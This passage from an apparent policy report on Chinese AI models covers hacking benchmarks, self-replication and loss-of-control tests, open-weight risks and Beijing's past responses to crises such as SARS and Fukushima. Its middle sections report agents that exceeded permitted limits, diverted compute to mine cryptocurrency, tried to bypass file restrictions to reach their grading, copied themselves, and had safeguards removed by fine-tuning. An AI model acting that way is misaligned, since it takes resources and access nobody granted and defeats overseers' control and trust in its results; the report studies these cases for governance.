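| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 74.7% | Moonshot |

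ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports the newest score, along with 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same test. Developers may choose settings that suit their models, so the earlier 32% and the new 74.7% are not directly comparable. But the rise is so large that settings probably don't explain all of it. The American models that averaged about 76% in July took full control in roughly half of the tasks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably do so in some.

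Two private firms published tests in November in which Chinese models came even closer to American ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. Five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did no better than GLM-5.3. The setting was artificial, though, and each model worked inside A Security's system of four agents.

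The evaluator Vals AI tested models on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek, so an attacker could afford to fail many times, and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

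The two private tests do not support Tom's Hardware's claim, made the same month, that Chinese models were falling short in cybersecurity in particular. Nor do they show that the British estimate of four to seven months is out of date, because they used different tasks and only some of the leading American models. Chinese models are at most several months behind in hacking, though all these results are benchmark scores.

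### Biological weapons

Much less is public about whether Chinese models could help someone make a biological weapon. In its full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This doesn't show that the model's answers would help a terrorist.

Chinese models seem to know a lot of biology. In the scores that ITHome reproduces, Kimi K3.1 Pro gets 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, while the American models get between 78.9 and 81.9. GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model are within about a point of Kimi, although GLM-5.3, which Zhipu makes, trails badly on many of the other tests in the same table. BioMysteryBench does not measure help with weapons, so the scores cannot settle whether these models could provide it, but they do make that question more urgent.

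A controlled user study would be the right way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one on a Chinese model. Such studies are slow and expensive, and Chinese companies now replace their best models every few months, so a study might describe a model that its developer had already replaced. That would give officials an easy excuse to dismiss the results, although an older model with open weights would still be in circulation.

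### Tests for loss of control

Chinese researchers were studying loss of control before the recent official warnings. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. The team gave each model tools to run commands on a computer, told it to make a working copy of itself there, and ran ten trials. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. In a follow-up in March 2025, the team found that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could copy themselves.

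The findings attracted attention because a system that can copy itself is harder to shut down. They were also easy to dismiss, because the researchers had asked for the copy, nothing on the computer blocked it, and any ordinary program can copy files. The experiment also can't be why Chinese standard-writers worry about self-copying AI, since TC260 had raised the possibility three months before the first Fudan paper.

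The work did lead to broader testing. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed recent frontier models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research beyond human control. It sorted the models by two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line marks an unacceptable outcome. No model crossed a red line. Most also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but certain reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, crossed it.

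In 2025, none of the models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. That result is now out of date, since a Chinese model completed an entire simulated network attack a year later.

In February 2026, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) updated five of the seven assessments and left out biological and chemical risks. It added harder cyber scenarios and examined what it calls "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and tools. Mis-evolution is closer to what worries Amodei than the Fudan experiment was, because the agent changes itself while working on something else. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce the risks.

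Other groups in Beijing have built their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of evaluations for frontier risks. Its authors, who include Zeng Yi, work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brian Tse's group, Concordia AI, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces the platform and its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

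Concordia started the platform because developers test their own models in different ways, nobody checks the results, and outside tests are usually done only once. Regular monitoring would make it harder for an official to dismiss a bad score as a fluke, because everyone could see whether the next model did worse.

### What developers saw their own agents do

The most persuasive evidence of dangerous behaviour in Chinese models comes from two engineering papers that are mainly about other topics. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to Alibaba, describes building an agent called ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers before the team had noticed a problem. The agent had acted outside its permitted limits.

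The team also found that the agent had diverted computing power from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal trouble. The researchers concluded that an agent can spontaneously develop hazardous, unauthorised behaviour during reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. In response, they created data to train and test agents on staying within their limits.

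Nobody set up this situation to test whether the agent would misbehave, so it is much harder to dismiss than the Fudan experiment. The damage was small, and the agent does not seem to have resisted when people intervened. But it took resources on real servers for a purpose nobody had given it, and a more capable agent might hide the traffic that exposed this one.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a September paper about the computer systems in which DeepSeek trains its agents, discloses a similar problem. After engineers restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to get around the restriction and read them. The attempt failed, but it corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. The engineers interpret this as the agent searching for answers to its task, and warn that checking an agent's final answer cannot show whether it solved the problem honestly.

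Some of the other failures in the paper look like accidents. One agent was supposed to practise an attack on a separate machine but ran it on its own machine, which crashed.

Like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, DeepSeek's agent tried to get at the means of grading it. The Chinese case was far smaller and stayed inside the company's systems. Chinese officials have cited American models when warning about loss of control, but DeepSeek's own engineers have now shown that training in China can produce related behaviour. An official could reply, with some justification, that the company found the problem and its restrictions worked.

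Outsiders have also caught a Chinese model taking actions nobody requested. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* describes tests by the research firm Cohere Labs on an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, the model tried to send a short text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. It also tried to download files from another Alibaba server in Singapore. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was probably an accident of training, though none ruled out a deliberate back door. An American politician would see this as spying, though an engineer is more likely to see it as a quirk of the model.

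One real-world attack may have involved a Chinese model. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios doesn't name the model or describe any damage. Even if the model was Chinese, people directed the agents, so the attack would be a case of misuse rather than loss of control.

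### Weights that nobody can recall

If a company finds that a closed model is dangerous, it can fix the model for everyone at once, block particular users or shut it down. It can't do any of this to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls such a release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework is unusually valuable as evidence because Concordia AI wrote it with Zhipu, one of China's leading open-weight developers, which accepts in it that its usual way of releasing models carries a risk it cannot undo.

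TC260 fears that users will remove models' safeguards, which are fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, so an attacker needs no special skill. The original developer cannot see any of this happening.

For this reason, the framework asks developers to judge a model by the worst that a well-funded group could make it do, not by how it behaves at release. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. If the danger is discovered only after release, hosting sites and defenders can only limit the damage by watching for altered copies and preparing for attacks.

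The size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse. ITHome calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the largest open models to be most useful to attackers with money and expertise. The protection is limited because other companies rent out access to open models and can choose how closely to monitor their customers.

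The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Open weights may not make loss of control more likely, since a closed model can go wrong too, but they could make it harder to stop. A company that discovers its closed model resists correction can at least withdraw it from customers, while thousands of copies of an open model would go on running.

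Open weights also limit what Beijing can keep secret, because foreign laboratories can repeat a classified test on a published model. Test results would be much easier to keep secret if the model's weights were unpublished. A government that wanted to keep the option of secrecy would therefore insist on testing models before their weights are published.

### Who reports the danger

American findings about Chinese models usually come with complaints about trade and security. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their shortcomings might endanger American national security. Weak security is a problem for users, but a Chinese reader could easily see the list as an attempt to promote American products.

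The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report dated 20 November, finding that the risks from Chinese models were growing and that ordinary evaluations might miss some of their behaviour. The report's foreword compares Chinese AI to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing from American networks, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The finding about risk may be sound, but few officials in Beijing are likely to separate it from the rest of the report.

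In one response to the American report, the journal Wenhua Zongheng placed an editor's note above its translation, warning readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that the security threats it described served to lobby for suppressing China. The note is the journal's opinion, not a government reply. Official enthusiasm for Chinese models is easier to document. In the month when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted the model and told readers that its full weights would soon follow.

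Chinese officials would find it harder to call British results part of an American trade war, although Britain's AISI gave up some of that advantage by testing Kimi K3 jointly with the American CAISI. They would probably be much less suspicious of work by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But they could accept its 2025 report without doing anything, because it found that no red line had been crossed.

Independent groups in China are somewhere in between. Concordia works with both the Shanghai laboratory and Zhipu, so its findings can reach people who decide on releases. But Concordia also depends on the cooperation of both developers, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them.

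Admissions by Chinese companies are probably the hardest findings for Beijing to reject, because Alibaba's and DeepSeek's engineers had no reason to invent faults in their own agents. But they published these cases voluntarily, and officials could persuade them to stop.

### What the findings have changed

Some findings have changed how Chinese companies release their models. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, and it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told The Standard that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Axios reports that Zhipu then published the weights, after acknowledging that it would be unable to control how people changed or used them.

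The delay gave defenders a little time but did not amount to pacing AI development. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was also defending OpenAI's closed models, a few weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help investigate that attack after American models refused, which is a good argument for having open models available.

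Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. The model solved 81% of the problems on Moonshot's own hard test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open models, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned.

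The filtered model was still far better at hacking than the previous, unfiltered Kimi model, which had scored only 33 on that test, Colville notes. Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also improved the model's hacking. The evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked the model above every other open-weight model on its cyber tests and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, as it had promised in October.

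It did so on the last day of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The Cyberspace Administration co-hosts the conference, whose theme that year was open source. In his keynote, Li Qiang praised open source as a way for countries to share the benefits of AI. A DeepSeek researcher told a conference panel that openness could amplify safety problems and that his company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities. He added that closed models carry security risks too.

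No Chinese rule is publicly known to have come from a finding about a Chinese model. In July, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), policy analysts said Beijing might soon change how it regulates open weights, as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. No published restriction on releasing weights seems to have followed. The May policy on agents addresses the kind of behaviour that Alibaba's team had disclosed, but its apparent trigger was OpenClaw, a foreign tool.

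No evidence that might force the government to act has been made public yet. Chinese models have produced many alarming benchmark scores, at least for hacking, and two companies have admitted that their own agents took unauthorised actions. But nobody has published a controlled study showing that a Chinese model helps people build a weapon, or traced a seriously damaging incident to one. So far the companies have decided for themselves how to respond, and the strictest response was to postpone a release by about two weeks.

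## How Beijing acted on evidence of danger in earlier cases

Nobody has yet seen the Chinese government respond to strong evidence of catastrophic risk in a Chinese AI model, but its responses to other dangers give some idea of its habits. This section covers six cases: two epidemics, a train collision, a nuclear accident in Japan, a car crash and the damage to the ozone layer. The most important details are when the evidence appeared, how long the national government took to act, what it restricted at home and how much it told other countries.

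### SARS

SARS, a severe lung infection, began spreading in the southern province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) describes how a team of experts from the province and the health ministry investigated it and finished a report in late January. The report was top secret, so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available.

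Chinese law made an outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it, so Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or Hong Kong. When the first patient in northern China reached a Beijing hospital on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the disease.

Guangdong finally held press conferences on 11 February. The same day, the World Health Organization received its first official report of the outbreak, which listed 305 cases and five deaths. Twelve days later, the province's propaganda officials stopped the news coverage again. China's legislature was about to meet and install a new government, and Beijing's city authorities hid the size of the outbreak from both the Party's leaders and the public. On 2 April, the cabinet declared SARS under effective control because the health ministry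 had told it so.

Much of the concealment therefore happened below the national leadership. Local officials feared that bad news would keep them from being promoted, and each level of government made the news sound better before reporting it to the level above. Officials in a city with a celebrated AI laboratory would have a similar reason to hide a bad test result from the central government.

Text messages, foreign reporting and a WHO travel warning had weakened the cover-up before it failed. It failed when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, accused the health minister of lying and Time magazine published his account on 9 April. On 17 April, the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's small top leadership group, warned officials against hiding cases. Within days, the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their Party posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits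 SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. Local governments then sealed off villages and apartment blocks and quarantined tens of thousands of people. By the end of May, the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *SARS* (2013). The outbreak made the government more open for a while. In May 2003, Xinhua reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 sailors, which the military would normally have kept quiet. But on the day the government issued new rules on reporting health emergencies, a Beijing newspaper warned that spreading "rumours" about SARS could bring five years in prison. The Institute of Medicine chapter warned that without deeper political change, the cover-up would probably happen again.

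### COVID-19

On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases, later identified as COVID-19, to local health officials. The city announced the outbreak on 31 December, but police then reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues privately. On 3 January, the national health authorities told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. They did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. The government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January, 27 days after Zhang's report.

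This was still much faster than in 2003. After SARS, China had set up an online system that let hospitals report suspicious cases directly to the national disease control centre. By most accounts, Wuhan officials bypassed it by insisting on vetting the reports first. The system could work as designed only if local officials let hospitals report bad news.

China told WHO about the outbreak within days. The most useful disclosure came from a Shanghai team under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen, which published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January without official permission. This let laboratories abroad start work on tests and vaccines immediately. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

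The government later became less open about how the pandemic had started. A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 did not get all the raw data it wanted on the earliest patients, and that July Beijing rejected the WHO's plan for a second investigation. By then, foreign politicians were blaming China for the pandemic, and any new detail could have become evidence against it.

Meanwhile, China kept some of the world's strictest controls on its own population for almost three years, at great cost to its economy. Evidently, a government that puts development first will give up a lot of growth to contain a danger it takes seriously. But the controls did not make China more open with other countries.

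### Trains and reactors

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then failed to show that the first train was on the line. The next day, workers broke up part of the wreckage and buried it beside the track. Millions of people complained online, many suspecting that the railway ministry was destroying evidence, and workers dug the wreckage up again. Propaganda officials ordered newspapers to cut back their coverage.

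On 10 August, 18 days after the collision, the State Council suspended approvals for new railway projects and ordered slower trains. Trains on lines built for 350 km/h would run at 300, and those on lines built for 250 would run at 200. But before the crash, a new railway minister had lowered the top speed to 300 km/h from 1 July, after his predecessor was dismissed for corruption.

The lower speeds also did little to address the cause, since the second train was travelling at only about 99 km/h when it hit the first. In December, the government published an investigation that blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management, and named 54 people as responsible. Its publication is evidence against the view that Beijing always hides embarrassing failures. Some trains went back to 350 km/h in 2017.

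The quickest of the six responses followed a foreign accident, at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami crippled on 11 March 2011. China first said its nuclear plans would not change, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. Five days after the earthquake, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants until it revised the safety standards. It also declared that all of China's operating reactors were safe, China Daily's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011) reported. The government could act without admitting that any Chinese reactor was dangerous or that any Chinese official had made a mistake.

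The environment ministry told operators to stress-test planned and existing nuclear plants, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). The Independent's *Beijing halts atomic energy programme* quotes the cabinet as saying that projects below the safety standards "must immediately cease construction". The Shaw Group, an American contractor working in China, heard that its projects would go ahead after a review.

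Inspectors finished their work by the end of 2011 and found no major safety problems. But in February 2012 the State Council refused to approve their report or the new safety plan and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima* (2012). Neither document was public then. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* reports that the State Council later gave the plan preliminary approval. In October 2012 it lifted the suspension. It would allow only a "small number" of new projects, all with third-generation designs, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. These designs better withstand a loss of power or cooling.

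The suspension lasted about 19 months and is the closest of the six cases to pacing. Building continued at many approved sites while the government slowed the start of new projects and raised their technical standards. The case also shows that Beijing can learn from a foreign disaster in a field where it has ambitious plans.

The closest AI equivalent so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found that some Chinese commentators presented it as another case of dangerous American AI, while others asked what Chinese organisations should do to protect themselves. Chinese regulators have since written more about agents that escape control but have not suspended development of any agents. The attack did much less damage than Fukushima, so it doesn't show that a worse AI accident abroad would have as little effect.

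### Assisted driving

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier in Anhui province at 97 km/h, killing three people. Seconds earlier, its assisted-driving system had alerted the driver, who took over. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) classes the crash as an AI incident, making it the only one of the six cases to involve AI. The cause was debatable because the driver had control at impact.

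The industry ministry acted while that argument was still going on. Eighteen days after the crash, it summoned about 60 representatives of car companies and told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to standardise software updates. The public learned of this from leaked minutes, which two sources confirmed to Caixin (*State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash*, 2025).

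Binding rules took much longer. In August, the government published draft requirements on recalls, updates and advertising, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), which also mentions earlier accidents and recalls. A draft national standard followed a month later and would require cars to monitor whether the driver was paying attention. Caixin's *China Drafts Rule to Disable Assisted Driving Systems for Inattentive Drivers* (2025) reports that 63% of the new cars sold in China from January to July that year had assisted driving, which indicates the commercial stakes.

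The ministry announced the final standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Companies could keep selling the cars during the 21 months between the crash and the date the standard takes effect. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) says the standard lays the groundwork for large-scale sales of smart vehicles, so officials probably saw safer systems as a way to sell more of them.

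Stricter rules cover cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision. China's mandatory standard for these cars takes effect in July 2027 (Newsgd, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). China also led work on the first global rules for automated driving, jointly with the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan (Ma, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026). A UN forum approved these rules in June 2026, setting common safety requirements and a shared method of checking the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars* (Wu, 2026) lists the senior posts China held in the drafting groups.

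The two governments could therefore agree on safety rules for one kind of AI while fighting over chips. But the Xiaomi crash didn't prompt the agreement. Canada's delegate recalled that the work had begun a decade earlier, according to a session report by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The agreement was also relatively easy to accept, because carmakers benefit when one design satisfies many countries, and a country that votes for such a regulation must start its own adoption process but need not adopt it in the end.

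### The ozone fund

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and CFCs, a group of chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. China stayed out. It was making more refrigerators every year, and its officials argued that the rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, should pay for the remedy.

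In June 1990, governments meeting in London changed the terms of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs. They created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing countries already had ten more years than rich ones to make the cuts. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was becoming expensive. China joined in June 1991.

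The evidence had been strong for several years by then, but China joined only after the terms improved. This suggests that Beijing may stay out of an AI agreement it considers unfair, even after seeing evidence of danger. But the effects of the evidence and the terms are hard to separate, because the evidence also grew stronger between 1987 and 1990, and rich countries would hardly have created the fund without it.

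China stopped almost all production of CFCs in 2007, ahead of its deadline. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising again, and a year later they used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, and the emissions fell. Air monitoring let other countries check China's compliance without entering its territory or trusting its reports, but it cannot detect an AI training run.

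### How far the cases agree

| Case | First evidence | National action | Delay | Limits at home | What China shared abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Mid-November 2002 | 17 April 2003 | 5 months | Quarantine, daily reporting of cases | Little until April 2003 |
| COVID-19 | 27 December 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 27 days | Lockdowns and travel controls | Early warning and genetic sequence; limited data on origins |
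| Wenzhou collision | 23 July 2011 | 10 August 2011 | 18 days | Slower trains, no new project approvals | Published investigation in December |
| Fukushima accident | 11 March 2011 | 16 March 2011 | 5 days | No new reactor approvals for about 19 months | Inspection findings still unpublished a year later |
| Xiaomi crash | 29 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 18 days to a warning, 21 months to a standard in force | Advertising, software updates, driver monitoring | Joint UN rules that were already in progress |
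| Ozone damage | 1985 | June 1991 | 6 years | Gradual end to CFCs | Regular reports under the treaty |

When the harm was visible, the national government usually restricted something within a month. SARS is the exception, mainly because officials hid the harm from the people who could have ordered a response. Once the Standing Committee stepped in, the government responded very fast. Restrictions were much narrower after the accidents than during the epidemics. After the accidents, the government limited new approvals, speeds or advertising, but left reactors running and assisted-driving cars on sale.

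Officials initially concealed information in the cases that reflected badly on them. They had little to hide about Fukushima because the failure was Japanese. The Xiaomi crash embarrassed the company more than the state, and Xiaomi published data on the car's last seconds within three days. This pattern suggests that information about a dangerous model would emerge slowly if the government had publicly praised the laboratory that built it.

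The case for a pattern in China's foreign commitments is weaker. China's ozone commitments fit the idea that it accepts limits when others share the costs and its rivals are bound too. The driving rules fit it partly. But making a commitment did not guarantee openness under pressure. After SARS, China accepted international health rules that require governments to report potential international emergencies quickly and keep sharing information about them, yet it still withheld information about COVID-19 that other countries wanted. The incident channel with Washington will have the same weakness if it depends on each side volunteering bad news about itself.

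### Would an incident close China's models?

Drawing on China's handling of COVID-19, Kendra Schaefer predicted on the Trivium China Podcast that only a major security incident could make Beijing restrict open-weight releases, and that it would then keep the details to itself. In an earlier episode, she described Beijing as balancing its models' competitiveness against security and its ability to control them. An incident would presumably tip that balance toward security, because the openness that helps Chinese developers win users abroad would then be endangering China itself.

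Her forecast implies that coordination is unlikely. The accidents of 2011 and 2025 support her prediction about rules. Regulators already knew that reactors, trains and driver assistance could fail, but they acted much more urgently after the accidents.

However, Beijing began moving towards controls on AI models without waiting for a public disaster. In July, its Commerce Ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-level system taking shape by August. Developers would release basic models freely and submit frontier models to a security review, while the most sensitive models would stay in China.

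On 16 October, soon after Schaefer's forecast, the Commerce Ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the core technology of models that rank among the world's top ten, and of models with at least 2 trillion parameters that companies trained on "important data", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A spokesperson said that terrorists or other malicious groups could use such technology against infrastructure and defence systems. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry also wants to keep AI under human control.

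The draft counts against the idea that only an incident would make Beijing act, but less than it appears to, because it would exempt technology that developers have already made public and automatically license open-source projects. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, three weeks after the announcement. Schaefer could still be right that only an incident would stop such releases.

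Safety may not be the main motive for the draft either. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the export catalogue has recently served as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. It also points to an unusual temporary duty to register exports while the ministry considers comments on the draft. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. If so, officials have not settled on a policy, and an incident during that period could strongly influence them.

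COVID-19 can also support the opposite forecast. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks after which Beijing shows no sign of cracking down on an open model called GLM 6. The Party tolerates the damage as part of becoming stronger, as it accepted sacrifices when it ended its COVID-19 controls. The scenario is fiction and not evidence of policy, but the same government did lock down Wuhan in January 2020 and abruptly let the virus spread in December 2022. A forecast based on the pandemic therefore depends on which of those decisions the response to an AI incident would resemble.

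Schaefer's prediction of secrecy has better support, partly from existing rules. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. American law has no general duty of public disclosure either. But Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, and a Chinese victim would be less free to do the same. Zhipu has removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

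However, Beijing became much more open about SARS after April 2003 and published the Wenzhou investigation within six months. Both happened before Xi took power, when Chinese newspapers and internet users had more freedom to embarrass officials. Colville notes that public information about emergencies has declined since then. The more recent cases should therefore count for more, but only COVID-19 and the Xiaomi crash happened under Xi, and only COVID-19 seriously embarrassed the state. Schaefer's forecast is plausible, though it rests largely on that one case. Secrecy also seems easier to predict for the first weeks after an incident than for later years.

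### Why AI may not follow the pattern

These six cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often Beijing acts on evidence of danger. They are famous partly because the authorities eventually acted. In 2008, Chinese officials and a dairy company delayed telling the public about poisoned baby milk, which made about 300,000 children ill. Adding that case would make the record look worse. Any list of known cases also leaves out dangers that officials successfully hid, so it probably makes concealment look less effective than it is.

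The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate what determined how fast Beijing acted. It acted quickly after Fukushima, but the evidence came from abroad, the accident was on television around the world, and delaying new reactors cost relatively little. Any of these could explain the speed. Even the length of the SARS delay depends on the starting point. It was five months from the first patient, but less than three from the arrival of the health ministry's experts in Guangdong.

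AI danger could be much harder to see than any of these harms. Officials could count the dead in Wenzhou and photograph the damaged reactors at Fukushima. A laboratory might find that a model could help build a biological weapon before anyone had tried to build one, and experts could disagree about whether the test meant anything. Such a finding would resemble the secret January 2003 report on SARS more than the explosions at Fukushima. That report did not mention that the disease was highly contagious, so the few officials who read it had little reason to hurry.

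Ozone is the best counterexample, since China accepted limits even though the damage could only be detected with instruments. But China had years to negotiate, and thousands of measurements agreed by the time it joined the ozone treaty, six years after the ozone hole was reported. A six-year delay in AI would span more generations of models than have been released since ChatGPT.

None of the six cases was part of a military contest either. The United States gained no advantage over China when Chinese trains ran more slowly, and no other country could use a 19-month gap in Chinese reactor approvals to build a better weapon. If Beijing suspended work on a frontier model, it would worry that a rival could use the pause to get ahead militarily. It would also have a military reason to keep the evidence secret, since an adversary could learn what China can do from a finding that a model is good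 at cyberattacks.

Visible disasters prompted most of these responses, and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi has warned the Party against waiting for one with AI. He wrote on 30 September 2026 in Study Times, a newspaper for Party officials, that AI could have its own "Chernobyl moment". Colville reports that Zeng argued nobody should develop or deploy a superintelligent system until its controllability is assured, and that he urged officials to prepare in advance instead of "passively responding" after a crisis. China accepted costly limits before a visible disaster in only one of the six cases, the ozone treaty, where it had the help of foreign money and a ten-year grace period.

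## What the US–China talks on AI have produced

China and the United States began negotiating over AI in 2024. The talks have so far produced two understandings about keeping humans in control of military decisions, a dialogue, and a promise to set up an incident channel. Neither government has agreed to any limit on how fast it develops AI.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to hold them. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

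Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic in favour of chip controls. This probably made it harder for Chinese officials to separate the company's safety appeals from American strategy.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to AI, and it came with no means of verification. But it was in writing, and it showed that Beijing would accept a narrow limit on the use of AI even during a bitter dispute over chips.

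The two governments then held no publicly known talks devoted to AI for almost two years. They may have discussed AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of that year's earlier summits, but does not specify which summit produced it.

### Two versions of the September agreement

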